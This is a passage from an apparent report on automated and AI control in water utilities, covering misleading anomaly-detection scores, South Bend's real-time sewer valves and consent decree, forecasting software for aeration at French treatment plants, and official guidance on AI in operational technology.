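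Point adjustment can make a useless detector look excellent, because it counts every reading in an event as correctly flagged if the program flags any one of them. The rule seems reasonable in that an operator needs only one alarm. For example, if 10,000 readings include ten events of 100 readings each, a program that flags 2% of readings at random has an 87% chance of hitting any given event. Point adjustment then credits it with about 867 correct readings against 180 false ones, for an F1 score of about 85%. Without the adjustment, its score is about 3%.

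*RoCA* (2025) shows the same effect in a comparison of scoring methods on SWaT, a widely used set of readings from a water-treatment testbed. Point adjustment and another popular measure, affiliation, both gave very high scores, and a simple baseline beat many deep-learning models. EPA's challenge shared part of this weakness because a single alarm was enough to count an event as detected. But it also reported false alarms per day alongside the detection rate, which would have exposed a program that raised alarms at random.

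Replacement scores can also be unreliable. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested newer measures on six datasets, none of them from water systems. With a single run, random detectors rarely scored close to the best real ones. But affiliation scores became unreliable once a developer could run a random detector three times and report only the best result. Measures based on the trade-off between precision and recall remained much more reliable. A utility should therefore ask a vendor how many versions it tried before choosing the one it advertises.

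An accurately reported score can still mislead when the test is small. Thompson, Branch and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting industrial discharges at an advanced water reuse facility using online instrumentation*, compared machine learning with fixed thresholds at a plant that purifies treated sewage. They wanted early alerts that would prompt staff to adjust the treatment, not alarms that would shut it down. Their best model was 99.2% accurate and the thresholds 98.3%, but the test covered only five days and one industrial discharge. Of the 120 hourly readings, the model got 119 right and the thresholds got 118.

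## Sewer control during storms in South Bend, Indiana

The tools described so far leave decisions to a person. In South Bend, a city of about 100,000 people in northern Indiana, software opens and closes sewer valves by itself during storms. The city credits this closed-loop control with most of a large drop in sewage overflows. It also used the system's data to negotiate a federal clean-up plan that costs $437 million less than the old one.

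### Full sewers beside half-empty ones

Trunk sewers carry South Bend's sewage and rainwater down to the St. Joseph River, where an interceptor, a large sewer along the bank, takes the flow to the treatment works. According to Lemmon, Wan and Li (2008), in *Interim Technical Report on CSOnet Distributed Control Algorithm*, before automation the junctions between the trunk sewers and the interceptor sent water below a fixed height into the interceptor and let the rest spill into the river. Engineers had set these heights for a worst-case storm, so in an ordinary storm a sewer could spill while the interceptor still had room.

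Suppose the interceptor can take 45 million gallons a day and each of three junctions lets in at most 15. A storm hits the east side, where the trunk sewer carries 40, while the trunk sewers at the other two junctions carry 5 each. The east junction lets in 15 and spills 25, although the interceptor has room for another 20. If the east junction could use that room, only 5 would spill.

### How the software shares the room

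South Bend, two universities and EmNet, a company they created, built CSOnet, a network for controlling the city's sewers during storms. The first sensors went in during 2008, and the network now covers about 150 sites. EPA's *Smart Data Infrastructure for Wet Weather Control and Decision Support* (2021) describes a control system, launched by the city in 2012, that operates nine valves on auxiliary pipes into the interceptor. Staff can override the system at any time.

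The software allocates sewer space like a market. *Reinventing CSO Solutions*, a set of slides by a city engineer (Fahey, 2018), gives an example in which the interceptor offers space at $3 a gallon. Two outfalls bid $1.50 and $2, and a third, which is about to overflow, bids $4 and gets the space. The prices represent how urgently each site needs room, and no money changes hands.

Lemmon and colleagues' 2008 design shows the mathematics behind this kind of allocation. At each moment the controller tries to maximise:

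C₁u₁ + C₂u₂ + … + C_N u_N

Here uᵢ is the flow that junction i sends to the interceptor, and Cᵢ is the weight that engineers give to that junction. A junction cannot send more water than reaches it, and the total cannot exceed what the system can carry. The water must also stay below flood level at every manhole. The solution is to accept all the flow from the junction with the highest weight, then from the next, until the capacity is used up. If total capacity is the only limit, the weights determine where sewage spills but not how much. When a manhole reaches flood level, its junction may add only as much water as the interceptor is carrying away, so the level stops rising.

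The valves follow an optimisation rule, and the hydraulic model simulates the sewers with equations for flowing water, so none of this is machine learning. The 2008 team did fit small statistical models of how the level at each junction responds to inflow, but in advance, using simulated data. Landers (2021), writing for the American Society of Civil Engineers, reports that the current system uses machine learning to improve its estimates of how coming weather will affect the sewers, but gives no figures for how much this helps.

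The University of Notre Dame's *CSOnet Control System* reports that the controller cut overflows by 24% to 40% compared with fixed heights in simulations of three storms moving across the city. An earlier version could cause local flooding where a junction had too little control over the flow. It also relied on flow measurements, which are hard to take in turbulent sewage, so the team redesigned the controller to use water levels.

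### How much less sewage reached the river

Fahey's slides give the city's overflow and rainfall for each year from 2005 to 2016. The table averages them over three periods, leaving out 2008 and 2012, when the city was introducing the sensors and the control system.

| Period | Overflow per year (million gallons) | Rain per year (inches) | Overflow per inch of rain (million gallons) |
|---|---|---|---|
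| 2005–2007, before sensors | 1,599 | 39.3 | 41 |
| 2009–2011, sensors | 963 | 36.0 | 27 |
| 2013–2016, sensors and control | 498 | 39.4 | 13 |

Overflow fell by 69% between the first period and the last, and average rainfall was almost the same in both. Annual rainfall totals are a crude adjustment, because an inch of rain in an hour causes far more overflow than an inch spread over a day. The city also excluded one storm in August 2016, which it rated a once-in-1,000-years event. Overflow per inch of rain still falls by 66% if all of 2016 is left out, so excluding the storm makes little difference.

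About half of the fall in overflow per inch of rain came before the control system's launch in 2012. Some of this may be due to the valves, which the City of South Bend says crews installed in 2010. But the sensors also showed crews where sewers were blocked, as the English alerts do. Before 2008 the city had 25 to 30 dry-weather overflows a year, and it eliminated them within 12 months.

The city's own rainfall adjustment uses a "typical year". By this measure, overflow fell 70%, from 2,000 million gallons to 607 million. Fahey attributes 931 million gallons of the reduction to CSOnet, which cost $10 million, and 462 million to other projects, which cost $105 million. These figures make CSOnet look about 20 times cheaper per gallon of overflow prevented.

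This split is only a rough estimate. The city had separated rainwater from sewage on about 3,000 of its 13,000 acres of combined sewers, and 3/13 of 2,000 million is 462 million. The city therefore seems to have assumed that overflow is proportional to area and credited CSOnet with the rest, which would include the benefits of sewer cleaning and of any improvements at the treatment works.

All these figures come from the city. EPA's guide repeats the 70% figure, but it credits Luis Montestruque, who founded EmNet, as a contributor. A fall this large and lasting is probably real, but no independent party appears to have measured how much of it the valves caused.

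### A cheaper plan

The United States and Indiana sued South Bend over its sewer overflows, and in 2012 a court approved a settlement called a consent decree. According to the Department of Justice's *Notice of Lodging of a Consent Decree Under the Clean Water Act* (2012), the work it required would cost about $509.5 million in 2007 dollars. The city later put the remaining cost at $713 million. That sum would have paid for seven storage tanks, a storage conduit and a second interceptor beside the first.

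The sensor readings suggested that the model behind this plan was poor. Fahey compares models by their Nash–Sutcliffe score:

E = 1 − Σ(oₜ − mₜ)² / Σ(oₜ − ō)²

Here oₜ is the observed value at time t, mₜ is the model's value, and ō is the average observation. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average observation scores 0. The old model scored 0.29 and the new one 0.93. Fahey does not say whether the 0.93 came from storms that the engineers had not used to fit the model, which would be a much harder test. Eric Horvath, the city's director of public works, told Landers that under the old plan the city would have built too much in some parts of town and too little in others.

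Engineers then used the new model to compare a vast number of combinations of tanks, pipes and valves. A known weakness of this kind of search is that the cheapest design that passes is likely to be one whose performance the model overestimates, just as the best of many break-prediction models partly owes its score to luck. Fahey's slides put the cost of the optimised plan at $200 million in 2018, but by 2021 the estimate was $276 million. This bias could explain the increase, as could more detailed design and inflation.

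| | 2012 plan | 2021 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining capital cost | $713 million | $276 million |
| Deadline | 2031, or 2036 in case of hardship | 2038 |
| Overflow target per year | 47 million gallons | 800,000 gallons, untreated |

The 47 million figure comes from Inside INdiana Business' *Clean Water Act Decree Amended for South Bend*, and most of the new terms come from the Department of Justice's *Amended Consent Decree* (2021). The two targets may not be directly comparable because the 800,000 gallons exclude discharges from three new basins. These basins will settle and disinfect whatever they cannot store before releasing it to the river. The decree limits how often they may discharge, but not how much.

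Horvath also said the new plan would capture and treat 99.6% of wet-weather flow, compared with 89% under the old one. The remaining 0.4% must measure something other than the 800,000 gallons, because otherwise total wet-weather flow would be only 200 million gallons a year, a tenth of what the city once spilled.

Most of the new plan's cost is still for construction, with storage and its connecting pipes accounting for about 68% and the expansion of the treatment works for another 11%. The cost table lists three new control gates at about $250,000 each. Much of the saving seems to come from better measurements and a different design, although the existing valves also reduce how much water the new basins must hold.

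### What the city must still prove

After finishing construction, South Bend must monitor rain and overflows for 12 months and check its model against the measurements. At each outfall, the model may predict at most one discharge fewer than the monitors recorded. If the gap is larger, the city must recalibrate the model. EPA and the state must approve the result.

The city then runs the model with the rainfall and river flows of 1992, which the decree defines as the typical year. The ordinary outfalls may spill in no more than three storms and release no more than 800,000 gallons in total. The basins may discharge up to nine times, which apparently means nine times each. During the recreation season, their discharges must contain no more than 235 colonies of the bacterium *E. coli* per 100 millilitres on any day. If the city fails the overflow test, it must propose further works. One clause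 sets the final report's deadline at the end of 2040, and another sets it at the end of 2041.

South Bend will pass or fail based on a simulated year, so a much wetter real year could bring more spills without breaking the limits. The model's numerical check covers only the number of spills, but the target also includes their volume, so a model could pass the check by predicting the right number of spills even if it underestimated their volume.

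### Three failures in one storm

EPA's guide gives no default valve positions for South Bend, so the storm below is hypothetical and its safe valve positions are based on how the pipes connect. The first priority is to keep sewage out of homes, even if more of it reaches the river. Wilmington, Delaware, which has a similar system, ranks flood protection above reducing overflows.

The safe position for a valve or gate depends on what it does. A diversion valve opens an extra pipe from a trunk sewer into the interceptor. When the valve closes, the older connection and the river outfall still work. A storage gate holds water back in a large trunk sewer, so the pipes upstream fill up when it closes.

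If rags cover the level sensor above a storage gate and its reading sticks at three feet, the software calculates that the sewer has plenty of room and keeps the gate closed. Sewage then backs up into basements upstream. The safe position for the gate is open, because the worst likely result is an unnecessary spill into the river.

A stuck sensor appears as a flat line on the operator's screen while readings from rain gauges and neighbouring sensors rise. EPA's guide recommends software that flags readings that vary too little. Without it, the screen may look normal. The guide also allows software to fill a gap in live data with the last valid reading. This would be dangerous while a sewer is filling, because the software would keep using the earlier, lower level.

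When a diversion valve loses its radio link to the network while open, its own level sensor still works, but it no longer receives data on whether the interceptor downstream is full. The safe position is closed, which returns the junction to the way it worked before automation. If the valve stays open, it may overfill the interceptor and flood low-lying homes downstream.

If the river is so high that the outfall cannot drain, closing the valve could flood homes upstream, so the local controller needs a rule for reopening it when water in its own manhole nears basement level. Local automatic control fits EPA's advice that a failing system should drop to the next simpler mode it can fully support. The operator sees an old reading and a communication alarm. The remote override no longer works, so someone has to drive to the valve.

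In rain heavier than any on record, every sewer fills and the market has no spare capacity to trade. The storage gates should open before the water behind them reaches basement level, and the diversion valves should close wherever the interceptor is near flood level. The amended decree keeps the old outfalls at the new basins open as relief points for storms like this.

The operator sees high-level alarms across the city and forecasts from a model that engineers never tested on so much rain. A closed storage gate would flood the homes upstream of it, and an open diversion valve could flood those along the interceptor. Even with every valve in the right position, some basements may flood because the pipes are too small.

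A stuck sensor at the storage gate is worse if the radio link also fails, because operators in the control room cannot see the fault and flooded roads may delay the crew. The gate therefore needs a separate float switch and a way to open without mains power or a command from the network.

### A saving or a thinner margin

The city, the university and the federal government present the avoided construction as a saving. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department, EPA and Indiana Amend Agreement* states that the smart sewers allow "fewer and smaller-sized" structures and better pollution control. The saving matters because the city's median household income is 35% below the national average. Horvath told Landers that under the old plan, one in five households would have paid 10% of its income for water and sewerage.

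One argument against the new plan is that it uses up a safety margin. Engineers often make sewers larger than necessary, and real-time control fills that spare room in ordinary storms. A second interceptor would have kept carrying water even if a radio failed or a forecast was wrong. With real-time control, the city needs working sensors, an accurate model and people who understand the software for as long as it relies on the system. If storms get heavier, the city can adjust the software cheaply, but doing so adds no capacity once the pipes are full.

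The new plan is easier to justify, mainly because the old one relied on a poor model. Extra capacity in the wrong part of town would not have protected the homes that flood. The tanks in the old plan would presumably have needed pumps and controls too. But the size of the remaining risk is unknown. The city could estimate it by running its new model with every valve in its default position, first for the typical year and then for the storm of August 2016. The difference in overflow and flooded homes would show how much the city depends on the software. The decree's monitoring programme does not require this test.

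## Automatic control of sewage treatment

South Bend's valves matter mainly during storms, but sewage treatment plants run automatic controls day and night. One of the main things they regulate is the flow of air into the sewage. Too little air lets ammonium pass into the river, where it uses up oxygen and can poison fish, while too much wastes electricity. Since October 2022, software that forecasts incoming pollution has taken over this task at more than 180 French plants, and economists have measured how much energy it saves and how often people switch it off.

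### Why bacteria need air

In an activated sludge plant, the usual type in Europe, bacteria live suspended in tanks of sewage and blowers push air through the water. Some of the bacteria break down organic matter. Others turn ammonium into nitrite and then nitrate, a process called nitrification:

NH₄⁺ + 1½ O₂ → NO₂⁻ + H₂O + 2H⁺
NO₂⁻ + ½ O₂ → NO₃⁻

Other bacteria then turn the nitrate into nitrogen gas, which escapes into the atmosphere. They use nitrate only when they have no oxygen, so the plant must also keep some tanks without air or stop the blowers at intervals. Too much air can therefore make the treated water worse by leaving more nitrate in it.

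By these equations, bacteria need about 4.6 grams of oxygen for each gram of nitrogen in the ammonium. *Nitrification kinetics, N2O emission, and energy use in intermittently aerated hybrid reactor* uses a slightly lower 4.18 grams. At 4.18 grams, a plant that treats 10,000 cubic metres a day and removes 30 milligrams of ammonium nitrogen per litre needs about 1,250 kilograms of oxygen a day for nitrification alone. Oxygen dissolves poorly in water, so the blowers must supply far more of it than the bacteria use. The same paper cites an estimate that aeration accounts for 50% to 75% of a treatment plant's energy spending.

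### Layers of control

The basic controller keeps the dissolved oxygen in a tank at a fixed set point. It usually works by a proportional–integral rule:

u = K × (e + (1/T) × ∫e dt)

Here e is the gap between the set point and the sensor reading, u is the correction to the air supply, and K and T are settings an engineer tunes. The first term depends on the present gap. The integral adds up past gaps, so the correction keeps changing until the gap is zero.

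Because a fixed oxygen set point does not respond to changes in incoming ammonium, many plants add a second controller that measures ammonium near the end of the tanks and raises or lowers the set point. *Sensor bias impact on efficient aeration control during diurnal load variations* (Samuelsson, Olsson and colleagues, 2021) describes this arrangement at Stockholm's Henriksdal works, where one ammonium controller gives the same oxygen set point to three aerated zones.

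This still reacts late, because sewage takes hours to flow through the tanks. A predictive controller instead estimates the coming load and changes the set point in advance. The Nansemond plant in Virginia has tried one, which its utility's director of digital water describes in a set of slides, *The X of Industrial Control, Data-Driven Modelling, and Digital Twins at WRRFs* (Sparks, 2025). Leaving out the correction terms, its formula for the oxygen set point comes down to:

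DO = K / (A − 1)

K is the oxygen level at which the bacteria work at half speed. A is the most ammonium they could remove with unlimited oxygen, divided by the amount they must remove to meet the target. If K is 0.5 mg/L, the oxygen set point is 1 mg/L when A is 1.5, 2 mg/L when A is 1.25 and 5 mg/L when A is 1.1. The air demand climbs steeply as the load nears the bacteria's capacity, and when A is 1 or below, the plant cannot meet the target however much air it supplies.

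The controller needs good estimates of the bacteria and the load. Nansemond's physical model of the process was off by 1.94 mg/L of ammonium on average, and two statistical models that forecast its errors cut this to 0.37. In the tank with the new controller, ammonium then differed from its target by 0.55 mg/L on average, compared with 0.81 in a tank with the old controller. After engineers tuned the new controller and added feedback from the ammonium sensor, the average difference was 0.20. This is a promising result from a working plant, but it compares only two tanks, which Sparks notes are physically different. The slides don't include a figure for energy savings or the length of the trial.

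### Energy savings at 164 French plants

The best evidence on energy comes from plants run by the French water company Veolia with software from the start-up Purecontrol. The software forecasts sewage flow, pollution and the effects of rain, then sends set points to the plant's existing automation. It replaced thresholds, most of which engineers had set when each plant opened. *Green AI in Industry* (Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues, 2026) followed 164 plants from January 2022 to July 2025, of which 139 came under AI control. The study compared each plant's change in electricity use with the change over the same weeks at plants that had not yet switched.

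The table gives their estimates for the first ten weeks after activation. They cover the whole plant, not just the blowers.

| | Software on all the time | Software as plants actually used it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | −5.4% | −3.0% |
| Carbon emissions from electricity | −6.0% | −3.3% |
| Electricity spending | −8.2% | −4.6% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 5.4% is 2.1% to 8.7%. Spending fell by more than consumption because nearly all the savings came when electricity costs most.

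In *From innovation to standard* (2026), Purecontrol claims an 18% cut in energy costs for aeration. Aeration uses about half of a plant's electricity, so the economists' 8.2% saving would be about 16% of aeration costs, close to the company's figure. But the 8.2% is for software that runs all the time, and the plants saved about half that on average.

Some individual projects report larger savings. In its press release *Innovative Wastewater Treatment System Enhances Efficiency and Sustainability* (2025), the research centre Kompetenzzentrum Wasser Berlin credits a system that coordinates industrial and municipal plants with a 15% cut in energy use. The French average is more useful to a buyer because it includes plants where the software made little difference. The economists found no detectable savings among the fifth of plants that had used the least electricity per unit of sewage.

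Abitbol and colleagues explain the savings with a model of an operator who must choose the air supply before knowing how much the bacteria will need. If a unit of air costs p, a surplus costs a further φ per unit and a shortage costs ψ, the best choice is the amount of air a for which:

F(a) = (ψ − p) / (φ + ψ)

F(*a*) is the probability that *a* units of air will be enough. If p and φ are both 1 and ψ is 19, the operator should supply enough air to meet the need in 90% of cases. If the forecast is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20% of the average need, the operator should supply 26% more than the average. Halving the standard deviation cuts this margin to 13% without making a shortage more likely.

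Whether the software saves more than it costs depends on the statistical method. The economists' preferred method gives savings of about €199 a week at full-time use, or €10,400 a year, against a yearly software cost of about €2,800. A simpler method in the same paper gives €74 a week. Because the software was on only 58% of the time, that would come to about €2,200 a year, less than the software costs. The economists have good reason to prefer the first method, since the simpler one can mislead when the effect differs between plants, but the gap between the two estimates is large.

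### What happened to the treated water

Staff at AI-managed plants had to test the treated water for ammonium and nitrate at least every ten days. Its quality mostly improved. Full-time AI control lowered average ammonium by 0.29 mg/L, from about 1.7, and average nitrate by 0.51 mg/L, from about 2.0. Ammonium rose by 0.29 mg/L at the tenth percentile and 0.11 mg/L at the median, but fell by 0.71 mg/L at the ninetieth percentile. This is consistent with software that reduces aeration when treatment is easy and increases it sooner when treatment is difficult.

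The odds of meeting the ammonium limit rose by 79%, but the share of samples meeting it rose by less. If 95% had met the limit before, about 97% would afterwards.

Part of this improvement may depend on when managers switched the software off. If they did so when ammonium was high, the worst days would count as days without AI, making the software look better than it is. Abitbol and colleagues repeated their energy estimate without the weeks when the software was deliberately switched off, but they report no similar check for ammonium.

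### Off for 42% of the time

After installation, the software was off 42% of the time. The economists sorted about 447,000 hours of interruptions by cause. In 46% of those hours, plant managers had not authorised the software to run. In another 24%, Purecontrol's own staff had taken over with manual settings. The economists attributed the remaining 30% to lost connections.

At 42%, the total time off would be about 630,000 hours, and the paper does not explain the difference. Managers kept the software off for between 14% and 19% of all hours after installation, depending on which total is right. The paper does not give their reasons or the number of times they intervened.

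When the economists dropped the weeks affected by deliberate switch-offs, the estimated saving fell from 5.4% to 4.4%, a change well within the margin of error. They had expected it to rise. In another test, plants with the software installed but switched off used 2.8% more electricity than before installation. Staff may have become less attentive or lost some skill at running the old controls, or managers may have switched the software off in weeks that needed more air anyway. The second explanation looks more likely, because the increase shrank to 1.5%, too small to distinguish from chance, once the economists allowed for deliberate switch-offs.

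### Savings in simulated plants

Many published savings come from simulations, and the wording can hide this. *Predictive control of wastewater treatment plants as energy-autonomous water resource recovery facilities* (2025) reports "experimental results" from a "full-scale" plant that needs no outside energy. The plant is Benchmark Simulation Model No. 2, a standard computer model for comparing controllers. *Wastewater Membrane Bioreactors*, a review of plants that filter sewage through membranes, warns against mixing savings that conventional controllers achieved at working plants with savings projected in simulations and pilots, which may not be due to machine learning.

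A benchmark simulation tests every controller with the same sewage and weather, which no real plant can do. But Samuelsson and colleagues point out that most studies of controllers assume accurate sensors, although the model could include faulty ones. Their own simulation of Henriksdal included sensor errors but left out storms, temperature changes and sludge that settles badly. Simulations also don't show whether a plant's manager would switch the controller off.

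A controller that saves money in simulation can cost more to run than ordinary rules on real equipment. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) tested a controller that learns by trial and error, on an industrial heat and power system rather than a sewage plant. Over 90 simulated days, it cut operating costs from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. Over three days on the real system, operating costs were 8.6 cents with the controller and 8.3 with the ordinary rules, and the temperature strayed about three times as far from its target with the controller. Three days is a very short test, but the predicted savings did not appear even though the developers had calibrated their simulation.

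### A sensor that reads 1 mg/L too low

Suppose the target for ammonium is 2 mg/L and the sensor drifts until it reads 1 mg/L too low.

| | True ammonium | Sensor reading | Controller's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drift | 2 mg/L | 2 mg/L | Keeps the air steady |
| After the drift | 2 mg/L | 1 mg/L | Cuts the air |
| Once the controller settles | 3 mg/L | 2 mg/L | Keeps the air steady at a lower level |

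The integral term keeps cutting the air until the sensor shows exactly 2, so the ammonium in the water ends up above target by the full sensor error. In practice the drift is gradual and the controller follows it day by day, while the operator's screen shows ammonium on target throughout. In a plant that treats 10,000 cubic metres a day, an extra 10 kilograms of ammonium nitrogen reaches the river daily. The bacteria also use about 42 kilograms less oxygen a day, so the fault would appear in an energy report as a saving.

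A technician can detect the error by filling a bottle beside the sensor, noting the sensor's reading, and having a laboratory test the sample. If the sensor reads 2 mg/L and the laboratory finds 3 mg/L, the sensor is reading too low, because the true value would be at least 2.4 mg/L even if the laboratory were wrong by 20%. A repeat sample rules out a mislabelled bottle. If the plant tests every ten days and the sensor's reading drifts down by 0.1 mg/L a day, the error reaches 1 mg/L by the time the next test is due.

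A second sensor can reveal the error sooner. If it reads 3 mg/L while the first reads 2, the operator knows that one of them is wrong, and a laboratory sample shows which. Until then, the true ammonium level depends on how the controller combines the two readings. If it uses their average, true ammonium settles at 2.5 mg/L. If it uses the higher reading, ammonium stays at 2 mg/L, but a sensor that reads 1 mg/L too high would then make the controller lower true ammonium to 1 mg/L, which wastes air.

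That waste can be expensive. Samuelsson and colleagues simulated a sensor reading 1 mg/L too high at Henriksdal, where the target was 1 mg/L. The controller was in effect aiming for zero ammonium. It pushed the oxygen set point to or near its maximum at busy times, and the plant removed about 25% less ammonium per unit of aeration. That is more than ammonium control normally saves compared with a fixed oxygen set point. Over a year, the extra electricity would cost as much as eight full-time instrument technicians. (The abstract blames sensors that read too low, but the detailed results and the explanation both point to sensors that read too high.)

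### From shadow running to automatic control

A cautious utility can introduce such a controller in stages. It first runs the software in shadow mode, where the software calculates set points from live readings but the plant doesn't use them. Engineers can then look for absurd set points, though they cannot see how the plant would have responded. The French plants had a similar training phase of two to three months, but Purecontrol was already setting the thresholds for the old style of control, so it wasn't a pure shadow run.

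In the next stage, the software gives advice and an operator decides. A simulator for the Avedøre plant in Denmark fits this stage because it is meant to compare plans 12 to 36 hours ahead. According to *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026), its typical error for ammonium is about 0.8 mg/L. That may be small enough to show which of two plans is better, but it is too large for holding ammonium at 2 mg/L.

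When the software takes control, the plant should only accept set points within certain limits. In the Henriksdal simulation, oxygen set points had to stay between 1.0 and 3.8 mg/L. These limits also reduce the effect of sensor errors. If 1.0 mg/L of oxygen keeps true ammonium at 2.6 mg/L, the faulty sensor reads 1.6 mg/L and the controller stays at its lower limit, which an alert operator might notice. The integral term must stop accumulating while the controller is at that limit, or the controller will be slow to respond when the load rises.

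Plants already use limits like these, which can be too strict. Sparks lists tight limits among the obstacles to good control at Nansemond, since a controller at its upper limit cannot add air when ammonium rises. A separate limit on how fast the set point can change prevents sudden jumps. If the set point may move by only 0.2 mg/L every 15 minutes, a mistaken request to drop from 2.0 to 1.0 mg/L takes at least an hour to carry out. This gives staff time to react, but it does not protect against a sensor that drifts over weeks.

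Plausibility checks look for readings that are impossible, frozen or changing too fast. A slowly drifting sensor passes all of these, so its readings need to be compared with another source. One such source is a "virtual sensor", which calculates ammonium from other data and cross-checks the physical probes. SUEZ, which sells such software, describes one at Élancourt, near Paris. *Ammonium Sensor Fault Detection in Wastewater Treatment Plants* (Tena, Peñarrocha-Alós and colleagues, 2020) presents a check designed specifically for slow drift, using a model of the process. Both methods depend on their models staying accurate.

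A controller can also use only a signal's rate of change, which is the same whether or not the sensor reads 1 mg/L too low. Thürlimann, Udert and colleagues built such a controller with a nitrite sensor in *Stabilizing control of a urine nitrification process*. This approach can keep a process stable, but a plant with a legal limit of 3 mg/L still has to measure the actual concentration.

A watchdog timer deals with lost connections. The plant's local controller restarts the timer whenever a message arrives from the software. If none arrives for, say, ten minutes, the local controller takes over with its own set points. The timer does not check the values in the messages, so it will not trigger a takeover if the software keeps sending wrong set points.

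The local controller must also not rely on the suspect sensor. Switching from predictive control to ordinary ammonium control does not help if both use the drifting probe, whereas a fixed oxygen set point does not depend on it. The Government of Ontario's design guideline, *Instrumentation and Control*, goes further and calls for manual backup for all automatic controls.

Real plants have used the return to basic control more than any of the other safeguards. The French plants ran on basic control for about 134,000 hours during what the economists classed as connection failures. Abitbol and colleagues do not report how ammonium behaved just after the plants switched to basic control, and neither they nor Sparks reports tests of rate limits or watchdogs.

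A newer method, *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), tries to decide in advance whether a learned controller is fit to run. It approves the controller, rejects it or abstains, and if it abstains, the conventional controller stays in use. In tests on papermaking and a standard chemical-plant benchmark, it reached a decision in 88.6% of cases and had a false-approval rate of 4.4%. It would need a separate test on sewage treatment, where the bacteria change with the seasons.

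### Why operators switch software off

Operators often have little to gain from saving energy. Rieger and Olsson argue in *Why Many Control Systems Fail* (2011) that a lack of proper incentives is a major obstacle to running control systems well. In the French economists' formula, p and φ are close to zero for an operator who gets blamed for a breach but never sees the electricity bill, so the best choice is to supply enough air for almost every case. Software that trims this margin adds risk for that operator and brings no benefit. *Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Supervisory Control of a Full-Scale Anaerobic Digestion Facility* reports similar caution with sludge digestion tanks, where operators often hold back to avoid upsetting the process, even when it has spare capacity.

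Operators may also distrust a result they cannot follow. Fuad Nasir, who studied data from a local treatment plant for his doctorate, says operators hesitated because they couldn't see how a model had reached its prediction (UWM's *Alum brings trust to wastewater treatment with ‘explainable AI’*). The engineering company Jacobs uses software to recommend settings for chemicals and air at dozens of sites but leaves the decision to staff. Its conference abstract, *Using AI at Treatment Facilities to Save Time and Money*, says past failures showed the need for staff trust and involvement. These accounts are plausible but come from people who develop or promote such tools. Counting how often operators switched a tool off before and after a plant added explanations would give better evidence.

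More hours in automatic mode are not always better. An operator who turns the software off because a laboratory sample showed 3 mg/L of ammonium has done the right thing. If plants recorded the reason for each switch-off and the ammonium level at the time, they could tell such cases from switch-offs caused by distrust. They could also check whether the software prevents the worst ammonium peaks or only appears to because managers tend to switch it off before the peaks arrive.

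## Official guidance on AI in control systems, and operating by hand

The French sewage plants could run without their forecasting software because the older controllers were still in place underneath it. Governments now advise every operator of essential services to keep a similar fallback. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* jointly with agencies including the FBI and Australia's cyber security centre, for a total of nine agencies from seven countries. Less than eight months later, an attack on more than 30 Minnesota water systems forced several cities to work by hand, which provides some evidence on whether people can still take over.

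### What the agencies ask of a plant

The advice has four principles. Utilities should understand how AI can go wrong and train their staff accordingly. Before buying AI, they should check whether an established tool would do the job. They should decide who is responsible for it and keep testing it. Finally, they should build in human oversight and a way for the system to fail safely.

The guidance is not binding, and CISA and its partners state that "all actions taken under this document are voluntary". They support their advice with judgement and invented examples rather than test results. Several companies that sell security products for control systems contributed to it. The guidance covers all essential services, so a water utility has to work out what it means for its own pumps and chlorine.

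The agencies prefer data to flow one way, out of the control network. A treatment plant could copy its flow and chlorine readings every minute to a separate server, where software predicts which pump needs servicing. An intruder on that server could not use it to reach the pumps. One-way flow works well for decision support but conflicts with closed-loop control, because set points have to travel back in. The French software, for example, needs this return path. A utility that wants closed-loop control could run the model inside the control network, or open a narrow channel that accepts only a few set points within fixed limits.

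The agencies want AI tested before live use, first on dedicated test equipment and then on a realistic copy of the system that includes real controllers. For example, a water utility could feed recorded readings to a spare controller on a workbench. This would reveal late messages or a wrong unit of measurement, but not how the bacteria in a sewage tank respond to less air.

Once the software is running, the utility should watch for drift and decide in advance when to stop using it. For example, if a demand forecast is off by an average of more than 10% over a week, the plant could go back to filling its tanks based on water level alone. The agencies also want operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real events. In Cincinnati, that comparison made the contamination alarms look very different from the test results.

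Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so a utility can acquire it without deciding to. The agencies therefore advise buyers to require disclosure in their contracts. The supplier should list the AI in its product, say where the models run and ask before training on the utility's data. It should also warn customers if it finds that the AI can give improper advice, and let them switch AI features off. The warning could be the most valuable of these terms, because a fault discovered at one plant may exist at many others. But a small utility has little power to negotiate these terms with a multinational supplier.

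The agencies advise utilities to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. They acknowledge that when software controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice. As a compromise, they suggest adding points at which a person must step in. For instance, a plant might let software change the chlorine dose by up to 0.1 milligrams per litre but require an operator to approve any larger change.

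If the software fails, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control, and its emergency plan should explain how to bypass the AI. The agencies don't set numerical limits for any of this, so a utility could follow all of the advice and still choose a threshold that is far too loose.

### Chatbots in the control room

The advice is firmest on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. CISA and its partners write that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and that it can hallucinate, or make up a plausible but false answer. Developers also usually build some randomness into LLMs, so an operator who asks the same question twice can get two different answers.

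Keeping a person in charge only partly solves this. Suppose an operator asks an AI assistant to summarise 80 overnight alarms, and the summary leaves out the one for high chlorine. The operator still makes every decision, but without knowing that chlorine was high. A cautious rule would be to check the original alarm or reading before acting on any answer that could change a dose, a valve or an alarm setting.

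According to the agencies, industrial companies typically use LLMs on their business networks, sometimes with data exported from the control network. Models used closer to the equipment are mostly predictive. Few water utilities seem to have published rules for their own assistants, so it is hard to know how closely they follow this pattern.

Even an assistant that cannot control the equipment needs wiring diagrams, equipment lists and descriptions of how the plant starts up and shuts down to help a technician find a fault. The agencies say these documents are especially valuable to attackers, and advise against giving sensitive data to models on outside servers. A utility may therefore have to choose between a less helpful assistant and paying to run one on its own computers.

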